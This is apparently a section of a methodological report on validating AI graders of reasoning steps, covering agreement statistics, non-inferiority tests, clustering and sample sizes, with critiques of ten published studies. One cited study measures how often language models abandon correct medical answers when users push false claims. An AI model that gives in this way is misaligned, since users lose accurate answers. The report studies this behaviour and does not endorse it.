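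Correcting a correlation also assumes that the experts' errors are independent of one another. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalyses SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers rated separately. The experts saw one another's scores before a second round of rating, and alpha among them rose from 0.41 to 0.71. As with any consensus label, some of that increase may come from the experts influencing one another rather than from greater accuracy. Any such influence would make the correction too small.

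No correction can show that a panel measures the right thing. Narayanan found that the same model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', even though the crowdworkers agreed well with one another. For coherence, the reliability of the average was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. The correction raises the model's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers at 0.03.

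### Showing that a grader is not much worse

Small studies often find no significant difference between a grader and an expert, even if the grader is considerably worse. Suppose kappa is 0.52 between experts and 0.50 between the grader and an expert, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.12 to 0.08. The difference isn't significant, but the grader's kappa could be 0.12 lower.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the grader is not unacceptably worse. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and then try to reject the hypothesis that the grader is worse by at least that much. With a margin of 0.05, the grader in this example fails. Under this test, a small study makes the grader more likely to fail, because a wide interval is more likely to extend past the margin.

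Equivalence tests have a margin on both sides, so a grader can fail by agreeing with the experts more than they agree with one another. Failing such a grader makes sense if the aim is to reproduce the variety of human opinion, but it rarely does if the aim is to find wrong steps. In either kind of test, the margin depends on how much harm a worse grader would do, which statistics can't determine.

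### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with experts into a non-inferiority test. It needs at least three experts and, applied to steps, works as follows:

1. Leave out one expert, and compare the grader and that expert with the others.
2. For each step, count how many of the remaining experts agree with the grader and how many agree with the left-out expert. Whoever has more agreement wins the step. In a tie, both win.
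3. Calculate the share of steps that each wins. If the grader wins 94% and the expert 96%, the expert leads by 0.02.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the expert's lead is below a margin. The recommended margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. It is larger for experts because replacing them saves more money and effort.
5. Repeat this for every expert, then correct for having run several tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure keeps the expected share of false wins at or below 5%, even though the tests share data.
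6. Calculate the winning rate, the share of experts against whom the grader succeeded. The grader passes if this is at least 0.5, which means two experts out of three.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging restaurant reviews, rating summaries and describing skin lesions. At least one of six models passed the test on eight of them with a plain prompt, and on a ninth when the prompt included four worked examples. No model passed it on MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations. On the skin lesions, the models did well on colour but poorly on shape, so a pass on one kind of judgment doesn't guarantee a pass on another. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and none of the tasks involved grading reasoning steps.

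Whether a model passed depended largely on the margin. The models failed on nearly every dataset when the margin was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one when it was above 0.3.

For reasoning steps, a margin of 0.2 is far too large. If each expert rejects 10% of steps, a grader that approves everything differs from the left-out expert only on the steps that expert rejects. The expert's lead therefore can't exceed 0.10, and the grader passes despite being useless. Calderon and colleagues point out the same problem with the SummEval consistency ratings, 89% of which were 5 out of 5, so a model that always answered 5 would pass.

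They suggest weighting each item by the inverse frequency of its majority label, so that wrong steps count as much in total as correct ones. If the left-out expert rejects 70% of the steps that the others reject, that expert scores roughly 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 higher than a grader that approves everything, so the grader fails, as it should. Studies of step graders need either this weighting or a much smaller margin.

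Calderon and colleagues also prove that a grader that always gives the panel's majority label never loses a comparison. The test therefore favors graders that agree with the majority, even when the majority is wrong.

### AltRA-Test and mixed panels

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same experts to label every item, or at least enough items in common to compare the experts. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement, so different experts can label different items. The test repeatedly resamples the items and draws three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three at random with the grader's label and compares the mixed panel's alpha with the all-human panel's.

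The margin is 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). The grader passes if the mixed panel's alpha plus this margin exceeds the human alpha in at least 95% of the resamples. If the human alpha is 0.53, the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.483. But the grader is in only two of the three pairs in a panel, so its agreement with the experts can be about 0.07 lower than their agreement with one another. Averaging over pairs also shrinks the gap in *DeepSurvey*. If its panels had three members, the gap of 0.018 between the panels would imply a gap of about 0.027 between the model and a human, and larger panels would imply a larger gap.

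Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. No model passed on ratings of loneliness in written text, where human alpha was 0.90 and the margin only 0.01.

The best evidence that passing reflects accuracy comes from a set of photographs with known labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But people labelled 94% of these photographs correctly, so the result is weak evidence about tasks on which experts often disagree.

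As human agreement falls, the margin grows and the test becomes easier to pass. In simulations, models that gave random labels began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. They acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the grader shares with the experts.

### A pass that did not show adequacy

A grader can pass one of these tests and still not be accurate enough to rely on. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) faced this problem in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, which evaluates their company's search service for scientific papers. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and a model called Jev, decided whether answers to medical questions stated, contradicted or failed to address required claims. Three experts with doctorates labelled 154 of the same claims.

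Both judges passed the Alternative Annotator Test against all three experts, with a margin of 0.2. Mean kappa with an expert was 0.59 for Sonnet 5 and 0.55 for Jev, compared with 0.48 between experts. By the usual argument, both judges were more than good enough to stand in for an expert.

Before collecting labels, Dorm and Vesterbacka decided to call a judge adequate only if the experts agreed well with one another, with an alpha of at least 0.80 on whether an answer stated a claim and 0.667 on the three-way label. The actual values were 0.53 and 0.49, so they did not call either judge adequate. They describe the result as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it".

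Correcting for unreliable experts would give Sonnet 5 a correlation of 0.59 / 0.69 = 0.85 with the correct labels. The correction assumes that the experts disagreed because of random slips, but they disagreed mostly about whether an answer had stated a claim or failed to address it, and alpha ranged from 0.75 for questions on sepsis to 0.20 for immunology. The experts seem to have applied different standards rather than been careless, in which case there may be no single correct label. The study supports the claim that replacing one of these experts with Sonnet 5 would hardly reduce agreement on the panel. It can't show that Sonnet 5's verdicts are right, and Dorm and Vesterbacka were right to keep their floors.

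### Applying the tests to nested steps

The t-test in the Alternative Annotator Test treats items as independent, and AltRA-Test resamples them one at a time. Neither test accounts for runs of disagreement within a trace, so both would pass graders too often if the items were steps.

Suppose a study has 300 steps from 15 questions, with two ten-step traces per question, and a margin of 0.10. In the grader's comparison with each of three experts, the expert alone wins 10% of steps, the grader alone wins 5%, and the rest are ties. The expert's lead is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.022 if steps are independent. The p-value is about 0.012, so the grader beats all three experts even after correction for multiple tests. The earlier design effect of 3.3 raises the standard error to 0.040 and the p-value to about 0.12, so the grader beats none of them.

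To account for clustering, researchers can run the t-test on the average difference between expert and grader for each question. For AltRA-Test, they can resample whole questions. They should also choose which expert to replace once per trace, because choosing again at every step would split an expert's runs of mistakes across panels. Narayanan used a similar method for the summaries, resampling the 100 source articles instead of the 1,600 summaries.

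With these changes, the 50 to 100 items said to be enough for these tests would have to be questions rather than steps. Even then, beating two of three people is weak evidence of how a grader compares with experts in general.

### Equal agreement with different errors

A grader can match experts on every average and still make a different kind of mistake. For example, 2,000 steps might contain 140 plain errors and 60 subtle ones. Each expert catches 70% of both kinds and misses the rest at random, while the grader catches every plain error and no subtle ones. Neither the experts nor the grader rejects a correct step.

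| | Two experts | Grader and an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Steps each rejects | 140 | 140 |
| Steps both reject | 98 | 98 |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Subtle errors each catches | 42 and 42 | 0 and 42 |

The Alternative Annotator Test can't distinguish the grader from an expert here, because the grader's gains on plain errors exactly cancel its losses on subtle ones. AltRA-Test can't either, because the mixed and all-human panels have the same expected alpha.

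A majority vote among three experts would catch 78% of the subtle errors, while a majority of three runs of the grader would catch none. Using the grader to assign rewards in training is also more dangerous than using experts. A model learns no consistent pattern from experts' random mistakes, but a grader that always accepts subtle errors can teach the model to make them.

Researchers can look for such a pattern by sorting the missed steps by type of error. In the example, any two experts both reject about 98 wrong steps. A third expert and the grader each miss about 29 of these, but all of the grader's misses are subtle errors, compared with about nine of the expert's. Real experts probably miss subtle errors more often than plain ones, so they mark fewer of the steps that would reveal the grader's weakness. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting subtle errors in correct traces,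 because they then know where the errors are even if no expert notices them.

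## What published studies of step graders support

The two tables below cover ten studies. Earlier sections described five of them in full and mentioned *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* briefly. The other four are new to this report. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find errors in answers to law questions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested whether models rely on their written reasoning by planting errors in it and classifying what happened next. *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) had a model sort reasoning steps by type. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared models with two experts.

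A dash marks a figure that is unavailable or doesn't apply.

| Study | Questions | Traces | Steps | People labelling | Independent labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 10 | 10 | about 45 | 3 | Yes |
| Jia and Mu | up to 500 | 500 | – | 2 | Yes |
| Belkhiter and colleagues | – | – | 1,000 | 0 | No human labels |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 6 | 48 | – | 2 | Yes, before they set joint grades |
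| *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* | 866 | 2,598 | 12,101 | 6, two per trace | Yes |
| MedPRMBench | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,763 | 2 | Separate, but both saw machine labels |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | – | 25 | – | 3 | All saw machine labels |
| AgentProcessBench | 200 | 1,000 | 8,509 | 2 | Separate, but both saw machine labels |
| LSR-Ben | – | 3,595 | – | 3 | Only in the first round |
| Hard2Verify | – | 200 | 1,860 | 52 in total | No, reviewers saw the first verdict |

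| Study | Agreement | Unit for the interval | Claim made | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | mean kappa 0.819 | – | Annotators agree almost perfectly | Three students labelled one model's traces similarly |
| Jia and Mu | kappa 0.927 | apparently single traces | People can tell reliably whether an error spread | True of these two people, but the study's own labels are less accurate |
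| Belkhiter and colleagues | kappa 0.78 with itself, 0.39 to 0.60 with other models | – | GPT-4o-mini labels steps reliably | GPT-4o-mini labels steps fairly consistently |
| Ospanov and colleagues | weighted kappa 0.76 | – | Models fall short of experts | Probably true on these six problems |
| *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* | alpha 0.726 | questions | Annotators agree on which steps are sound | These six people would agree about as well on similar questions |
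| MedPRMBench | kappa 0.691 | traces, one per question | Physicians agree on step labels | These two largely agree when they see the same proposals |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | PABAK 0.853, kappa 0.067 | – | Disagreements are rare | Experts accept most of the annotations |
| AgentProcessBench | kappa 0.767 | – | Experts agree, and suggestions added little bias | These two agree well when both see the suggestions |
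| LSR-Ben | 72% to 92% unanimous | – | Rounds of objections produce high agreement | Annotators mostly agree after reading one another's reasons |
| Hard2Verify | – | – | Independent checks confirmed the labels | Reviewers approved labels they had already seen |

### Ten traces of legal reasoning

Mishra and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions about US civil procedure. One question asks where a woman is legally domiciled if she has moved to Denver for a two-year course and has no definite plans to leave. Four students, who could consult experts' answers to the questions, marked errors in the models' reasoning, such as misread rules and invented facts.

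To measure agreement, three of the students separately labelled ten traces by Mistral-7B, a small model. The kappas for the three pairs were 0.862, 0.783 and 0.813. Mistral averaged 4.5 steps per trace, so the comparison covers only about 45 steps, of which perhaps 30% were wrong. If the students marked each step only as right or wrong, each pair disagreed on three or four steps. With a within-trace correlation of 0.20, the 95% interval for the mean kappa runs from about 0.60 to 1.

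The data therefore rule out poor agreement but don't establish "almost perfect" agreement, even for these three students. A different panel could also give a very different result. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, alpha among the bar examiners ranged from 0.22 to 0.76 depending on which examiner the analysis left out.

A larger comparison with the students' final labels provides more useful evidence about the GPT-4o-based grader. The comparison covers 30 questions, each answered by four models. This table adds up the published counts for the four models.

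| | Grader: wrong | Grader: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: wrong | 115 | 17 | 132 |
| Students: right | 44 | 361 | 405 |
| Total | 159 | 378 | 537 |

Mishra and colleagues emphasise that the grader found 87% of the errors, but the table also shows that the students had accepted 28% of the steps it rejected. Kappa is 0.71, and specific agreement on wrong steps is 0.79. With the correlations used earlier for the invented study (0.20 within traces and 0.05 between traces on the same question), the interval for kappa is about 0.60 to 0.82. Bootstrapping over the 30 questions would replace these assumed correlations with the real ones and require no new labels.

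Even so, the figures probably overstate the grader's performance. The team developed its error categories on the same 120 traces, and the students compared their labels and explanations with the grader's instead of judging its output blind. The result also applies only to GPT-4o. With the same prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash found 78% of the errors in Mistral's traces but accepted only 21% of the correct steps. Its kappa works out to about zero, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o on those traces.

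### Planted errors and a kappa of 0.927

Jia and Mu took traces that had reached the right answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error (bypass), notice and fix it (self-correction), or follow it to a wrong answer (propagation). A program labelled the clear cases, and Claude Haiku judged the rest.

Two annotators labelled 500 of the 21,238 continuations without seeing the existing labels. They agreed on 97.4%, with a kappa of 0.927 (interval 0.886 to 0.964). Clustering probably matters little here, since a sample this small contains few continuations of the same trace. But the interval doesn't account for how agreement might vary with other annotators.

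The annotators disagreed on 13 rows. In 12 of them, one chose bypass and the other self-correction, and Jia and Mu adopted whichever label matched their own. This tie-break slightly favours the study's labels. Leaving out the 12 rows lowers the match between those labels and the human consensus from 76.0% to 75.4%. The tie-break doesn't affect the kappa of 0.927, which compares the annotators' original labels.

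The study's labels matched the consensus in only 76.0% of cases, which matters more than the tie-break. The published counts imply a kappa of only about 0.5 between the study's labels and the consensus, far below the 0.927 between the two annotators. Of 119 continuations that the study had labelled as self-correction, the annotators labelled 86 as bypass. The sample deliberately included many doubtful cases, but the match was only 76.7% even among 60 rows drawn at random. The study's estimate that models corrected themselves in 27% of cases is therefore probably much too high.

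Jia and Mu recognise this problem and base their main conclusion on a simpler distinction, whether or not the error propagated. The annotators agreed with each other on this in every row, and with the study's labels in 96.2% of rows. Jia and Mu conclude that errors propagate more often on harder tasks, with published rates of 3.9% on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), 22.3% on MMLU (general knowledge) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning).

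The last rate is doubtful because the annotators rejected 14 of the 35 propagation labels in a special sample from BIG-Bench Hard, where the program had misread the model's final answer. Removing the same share from the full data would lower the rate from 40.9% to about 25%, with a range of 18% to 30%. The contrast with GSM8K would remain, but most of the gap between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU could disappear. In the random sample, people found propagation in 6 of 25 BIG-Bench Hard cases and 4 of 27 MMLU cases, which is too few to settle the question. Multistep arithmetic supports the conclusion better, because the program compares whole numbers in that task and so avoids this fault. It found that 64.5% of planted numerical errors propagated.

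Two corrections are possible with the existing data. One is to repair the program and rescore every BIG-Bench Hard answer, and the other is to change the judge's prompt. Jia and Mu had already tried a stricter definition of self-correction, with which the judge matched the human consensus on 84.2% of the relevant rows, compared with 63.0% for the original prompt.

### A step labeller checked against other models

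Belkhiter and colleagues want to stop models from reasoning longer than necessary. Their system counts steps of a chosen type, such as verification, and ends the reasoning when the count reaches a limit. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort steps into 13 types, and trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels.

One study checked GPT-4o-mini by running it five times on 1,000 steps. Fleiss' kappa between the runs was 0.78. The labels it gave most often to each step had a kappa of 0.60 with those of GPT-4o, 0.46 with Llama 3.3 and 0.39 with Mixtral. The study concludes that GPT-4o-mini is a reliable annotator, but the comparison includes no human labels.

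Agreement between models can set an upper limit on their accuracy. If chance agreement over the 13 types is 15%, a kappa of 0.60 means that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o chose the same type for 66% of steps. At most one of them can be right on each of the remaining 34%, so their average accuracy can't exceed 83%. Agreement doesn't set a lower limit, because two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. The success of the small classifiers doesn't set one either, since a classifier can learn consistent mistakes as easily as correct labels.

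The effective sample may also be smaller than 1,000 steps. These traces average 95 steps, so the sample could come from as few as 11 traces if the researchers sampled whole traces.

The paper's main practical result is that stopping early cut the length of the reasoning by 20% to 50%, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy by checking final answers, so the method can work even if people would describe the steps differently.

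The team could use the existing labels to report agreement separately for each step type that triggers a stop. Confusion between two other types lowers the overall kappa but wouldn't affect the system. But showing that a step labeled "verification" is actually verification would require people to label some of the traces.

### Forty-eight olympiad proofs

For their main benchmark, Ospanov and colleagues took official-style solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them. Two experts independently graded the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme, then discussed their disagreements and set joint grades. Their original grades were identical for 58% of proofs and within one point for 85%, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76.

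Since the experts graded independently first, discussion can't have inflated this figure. The small number of problems, only six, is a greater weakness. If we treat weighted kappa as a correlation, 48 independent proofs would give an interval of about 0.61 to 0.86. The interval widens to about 0.46 to 0.90 if we assume a correlation of 0.10 between proofs of the same problem and allow for the small number of problems.

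Every model scored below 0.70 against the joint grades, even when given a reference solution and the marking scheme. Comparing those scores with the 0.76 correlation between the two experts understates the experts' lead, because a third expert of the same quality should correlate at about 0.81 with the average of the first two. The way the labels were made therefore doesn't change the conclusion that the models fall short, but six problems are weak evidence about other competitions.

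A bootstrap over six problems would be unreliable. The researchers could instead compare each model with each expert's original grades, one problem at a time. If the experts agreed more with each other than with the model on all six problems, that would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference, since it would happen by chance only once in 64 attempts.

The 48 proofs are less suitable for judging MABGrader, the paper's own grading method, because the team also used them to choose one of its settings. The grades apply to whole proofs, so they don't show whether a model found the right mistake. The team could test this without new expert grades by checking whether the models' written explanations identify the planted errors.

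### Intervals that keep questions together

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* has the strongest design of the ten for measuring agreement on steps. Three models each answered 866 questions. Six annotators labelled the traces, with two working independently on each, and no annotator saw more than one trace per question. For whether a step was sound, alpha was 0.726, with an interval of 0.706 to 0.744 from a bootstrap that kept each question's traces and labels together. The paper also reports raw agreement (95.1%), the share of labels that were "sound" (90.0%) and specific agreement on unsound steps (0.754), so readers don't have to rely on one coefficient.

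Clustering had almost no effect on the interval, which is no wider than 12,101 independent steps would give. The annotators disagreed on about 590 steps, and 595 traces contained such a disagreement, so nearly every disputed trace had just one disputed step. The labelling rule probably helped prevent runs of disagreement, because a step could count as sound if it followed from earlier steps.

The design effect in MedPRMBench was also only about 1.3. Both studies used short traces, averaging fewer than six steps, so their results don't show that clustering is harmless in traces with hundreds of steps or when raters must reject every step after an error.

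Correcting for clustering also changed little in two related studies. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) tests models that check final answers, with up to six related results per original problem. Resampling whole problems changed none of its conclusions. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) covers errors in medical text. Its intervals were narrower when based on sections than when based on whole responses, but their limits differed by at most three percentage points of recall.

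Among the ten studies, only *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* and MedPRMBench appear to report an interval that keeps each question's data together. None appears to divide the variance in step labels among questions, traces, steps and raters. The ten studies are not a random sample, so these counts don't show how common either practice is in the field. The closest full variance analyses concern whole texts, such as the essays in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* and the chatbot replies that Messing studied.

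The data from *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* would support most of such an analysis, because six annotators rotated through the traces and each question has three traces. The analysis could estimate how much the annotators differ in strictness, which the published interval doesn't account for. It couldn't separate an annotator's strictness on a particular question from their strictness on a particular trace, because no annotator read two traces for the same question.

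### When a quick check is enough

Researchers who only want to know whether a grader is broken need far less data. Going by the legal study, Gemini 1.5 Flash would accept about 4 of 20 correct steps, while the GPT-4o grader would accept about 18. Raw agreement on a few dozen steps would be enough to detect Gemini's failure, and correcting for clustering would not change that conclusion. The sample also needs plenty of wrong steps, or a grader that approves everything will pass.

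A small study can also be enough when the label is simple and agreement is very high. For *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two of the authors labeled 100 traces by whether the model had mainly tried to solve the problem or had concluded that it was unsolvable. The judge's kappa was 0.94 with each author, and the authors' kappa with each other was 0.96. If the two labels were equally common, the judge disagreed with each author on three traces. A larger study probably wouldn't change the decision to use this judge.

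A grader that passes a quick check may still not be good enough for a more demanding use. Xie and colleagues, who reward individual steps during training, compared their judge with labels that two of them gave to 664 items from 100 traces. The judge and the human labels agreed on whether the solution satisfied an item in 89.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.76, so the judge works. But the training method also depends on linking each item to the right step, and the judge chose the same step as the humans only 80.7% of the time. Sorting the existing mismatches by type of step would help show whether they are scattered or form a pattern that the model being trained could learn.

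A judge can also pass because the experts it is compared with often disagree with each other. In *Learning How to Cube* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two experts sorted 50 traces by the main heuristic used in each. Claude's kappa with the experts was 0.45 and 0.48, while the experts' kappa with each other was 0.37. This is reasonable evidence that Claude has no major fault as a judge, but the experts need to find out why they disagree so often before anyone relies on its labels.

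## How many questions, traces and experts a study needs

A study that only has to estimate kappa to within 0.10 can be much smaller than one that must show that a grader is at most two percentage points worse than an expert. In either case, researchers can calculate how many independent steps they would need and convert that number into questions.

### Estimating agreement to a given margin

Suppose researchers expect a kappa of 0.56, as in the invented study, and want a 95% margin of ±0.10. The simplest standard error for kappa treats chance agreement as a known number:

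SE(κ) = √[Po(1 − Po) / n] / (1 − Pe)

Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to 0.10 and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 / 0.10)² × (0.92 × 0.08) / 0.18² = 873 independent steps

With two ten-step traces per question and the correlations assumed earlier (0.20 within traces and 0.05 between traces on the same question), the design effect is 3.3. The study therefore needs about 2,880 steps, or 144 questions. The table shows how these figures change with the number of traces per question.

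| Traces per question | Design effect | Steps | Questions | Traces an expert must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2,440 | 244 | 244 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2,880 | 144 | 288 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 3,750 | 94 | 375 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 5,500 | 69 | 550 |

Using one trace per question requires the least reading but the most questions. This design takes the least work if questions are plentiful, as in school mathematics. If somebody has to write each question from scratch, two traces per question may take less work overall. Adding more traces soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.05 between traces, one question can never provide more information than 1/0.05 = 20 independent steps, so the study needs at least 44 questions however many traces each one has.

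Gerke and colleagues describe a medical study with this problem. Two raters judged 2,625 stained spots on artery walls, but they all came from five blood vessels in three patients. The student who ran the study asked for statistical help only after collecting the data, and as far as Gerke and colleagues know, nobody reported the agreement analysis. They would have preferred fewer spots per vessel and more vessels and patients, although they acknowledge that many spots from a few vessels were cheaper to obtain.

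Having experts grade only a few steps per trace reduces the number of labels a study needs but can increase the number of steps experts have to read. If an expert labels three random steps in each trace, with one trace per question, the design effect falls to 1.4 and the study needs about 1,220 labels instead of 2,440. But those labels come from 407 traces, and the expert has to read each trace as far as the last chosen step, which is the eighth on average. The expert therefore reads about 3,360 steps instead of 2,440. The study also loses the position of the first error and any verdict on whole traces.

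These figures depend on several approximations. A formula that also allows for variation in chance agreement gives about 750 independent steps instead of 873, so the simpler formula overestimates how many are needed. The calculation also assumes that traces are equally long and that clustering affects kappa as much as it affects raw agreement. The figures depend most on the guessed correlations. If the within-trace correlation were 0.40 instead of 0.20, the design with two traces per question would need 223 questions instead of 144.

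The number of steps needed also depends on the share that are wrong. If only 2% of steps were wrong and the grader's hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, the fuller formula would give about 1,860 independent steps instead of 750.

For numerical scores, such as grades for whole traces, researchers can plan for a reliability coefficient instead. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, examine the case where each subject has its own set of k raters. A common approximation for the variance of the estimated reliability ρ is then

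var(ρ) ≈ 2(1 − ρ)²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]² / [nk(k − 1)]

For an expected reliability of 0.70 and a margin of ±0.10, the formula gives 100 traces with two experts each, 67 with three or 50 with five. The first two designs require about 200 readings in total, and the third requires 250. The formula assumes that the traces are independent, so each has to answer a different question.

Mondal and colleagues distinguish three ways of setting the target. Researchers can plan for the interval to have a certain expected width, for it to be no wider than that with a stated probability, such as 90%, or for a test to show that reliability exceeds a threshold. The second target needs a larger sample than the first, but a study planned only for the expected width has roughly an even chance of ending up with a wider interval.

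### Showing that agreement exceeds a threshold

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) published an unusually complete calculation of this kind in *Why LLMs Give In*. They studied how often language models abandon a correct medical answer when a user makes a false claim, and used a model to judge 1.2 million trials. To validate the judge, they wanted to show that its average kappa with two human raters was above 0.60, assuming a true value of 0.80.

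The calculation starts with the number of independent items:

n = (zα + zβ)² × Po(1 − Po) / [(0.80 − 0.60)² × (1 − Pe)²] ≈ 173

Here Po is the raw agreement that corresponds to a kappa of 0.60, and the two z values set the risks of a false positive and a false negative. The published result implies a 5% risk of each.

They planned 48 items per medical question and assumed a correlation of 0.05 within questions, so the design effect was 1 + 47 × 0.05 = 3.35. They also assumed a correlation of 0.50 between the two raters' results, so averaging over both raters reduced the variance to (1 + 0.50)/2 = 0.75 of its value for one rater. They therefore needed 173 × 3.35 × 0.75 ≈ 435 items, and planned 480.

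Those 480 items came from only ten medical questions, so the calculation depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.05. If the correlation were 0.10, ten questions could provide at most as much information as 100 independent items, or 133 after averaging over two raters. Adding more trials on the same ten questions could not raise that number to 173.

The two raters also reconciled their disagreements, and the published kappa of 0.866 measures the judge's agreement with the reconciled labels. The calculation was for the average of the judge's kappas with each rater, which would probably be somewhat lower.

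Ping and colleagues chose items so that the judge had given each of its two verdicts about equally often. This fixed chance agreement at 0.50 and greatly reduced the number of items needed. In the whole experiment, the judge found that the model had given in to the user in only 4.65% of eligible trials. If both the judge and the raters had used that label at that rate, chance agreement would have been 0.91, and the study would have needed about 1,180 independent items by the same formula, instead of 173. With 10% of labels positive, as in the invented study, the formula would have given about 560.

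The number of items needed also depends on the expected kappa. If the true value were 0.70 instead of 0.80, the gap to the threshold would be half as large and the study would need four times as many items. Showing that a grader is only slightly better than the threshold may require an impractically large study.

### Comparing two graders

When two graders label the same steps, the only steps that help to separate them are those where exactly one of them matches the expert. Suppose one grader agrees with the expert on 92% of steps and the other on 90%. The first alone matches the expert on 4% of steps and the second alone on 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a study needs

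n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 1,170 independent steps

If the graders labelled separate samples, each would need about 3,210 steps. With a design effect of 3.3, the shared sample needs about 3,860 steps from 193 questions. This design effect has to be calculated for the difference between the graders.

Many published comparisons of AI systems are probably too small to detect the differences they report. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 scores, on a scale of 0 to 5, that language models gave to other models' answers. With one judge and the usual number of items, the smallest detectable difference between two systems ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points. The judges scored whole answers rather than steps, and one judge was deliberately weak, which raises the smallest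 detectable difference.

### Replacing an expert

The margin of a non-inferiority test largely determines the size of the study. Suppose that a grader and an expert are equally good, and that on 15% of steps exactly one of them agrees with another expert. To have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.05, the study needs about 370 independent steps, or 61 questions at a design effect of 3.3. With a margin of 0.02, it needs about 2,320 independent steps, or 383 questions.

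Published work on tests for replacing a human annotator suggests that smaller samples can be enough. Omar and colleagues conclude that about 100 items often suffice for AltRA-Test. In their simulations, models more accurate than the human annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. In experiments with real data, they found, for each model that passed with 300 items, the smallest sample with which it would still have passed. The median was 111 items.

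*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which also tests whether a model can replace one of several annotators, uses a formula to set an even lower minimum of 32 items. However, the paper enters 0.95 for z, which seems to be the confidence level rather than the matching multiplier (1.645 for a one-sided test). The minimum in such formulas normally grows with the square of the multiplier, so the corrected minimum would be about 96 items.

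None of these items is comparable to a reasoning step. The calculations also treat items as independent. At a design effect of 3.3, 100 independent items correspond to 330 steps, which would come from only 17 questions, too few for a reliable bootstrap. If 10% of steps were wrong, 100 steps would contain only about ten errors. Omar and colleagues found that tasks with two possible labels need more items than tasks with several, and their main simulations used four. A safer target is therefore at least 100 questions. Since AltRA-Test needs three human labels per item, even one trace per question would require 300 readings.

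### Trading questions against experts

So far the calculations cover the sampling of questions and traces but not of experts. A D-study covers both. As in the earlier example of the essay exam, it divides each variance component by the number of things the study averages over, a rule that Stanford AIMS Lab applies to items and raters. For a grader's average agreement with experts, when every expert reads every question, it becomes

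error variance = σ²(Q)/q + σ²(E)/e + σ²(QE)/(qe)

Here q is the number of questions and e the number of experts. σ²(Q) measures how much agreement varies between questions, σ²(E) how much it varies between experts, and σ²(QE) how much particular experts differ from the grader on particular questions.

Suppose the components are 0.006, 0.0004 and 0.006, where each question has two ten-step traces. The first and last add up to 0.012, which matches the clustering assumed for the invented study, and the middle one means that experts' agreement rates have a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the budget covers 300 readings of a question and its two traces, the researchers can choose among these designs:

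| Experts | Questions | Standard error of agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 60 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.6 |

Four or five experts are best here, but three are nearly as good. If recruiting and training each expert costs as much as 20 readings, the best number falls to three or four. With one expert, the standard error can't fall below 2.0 points even with unlimited questions.

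Rotating experts through the questions works better than having every expert read every question. If each of 150 questions goes to two of five experts, the total is still 300 readings, but the standard error is 1.2 points. Every step also gets two independent labels, so the researchers can measure how well the experts agree.

The calculation treats the components as known. If the experts differ more than expected, the true error will be larger than the table suggests.

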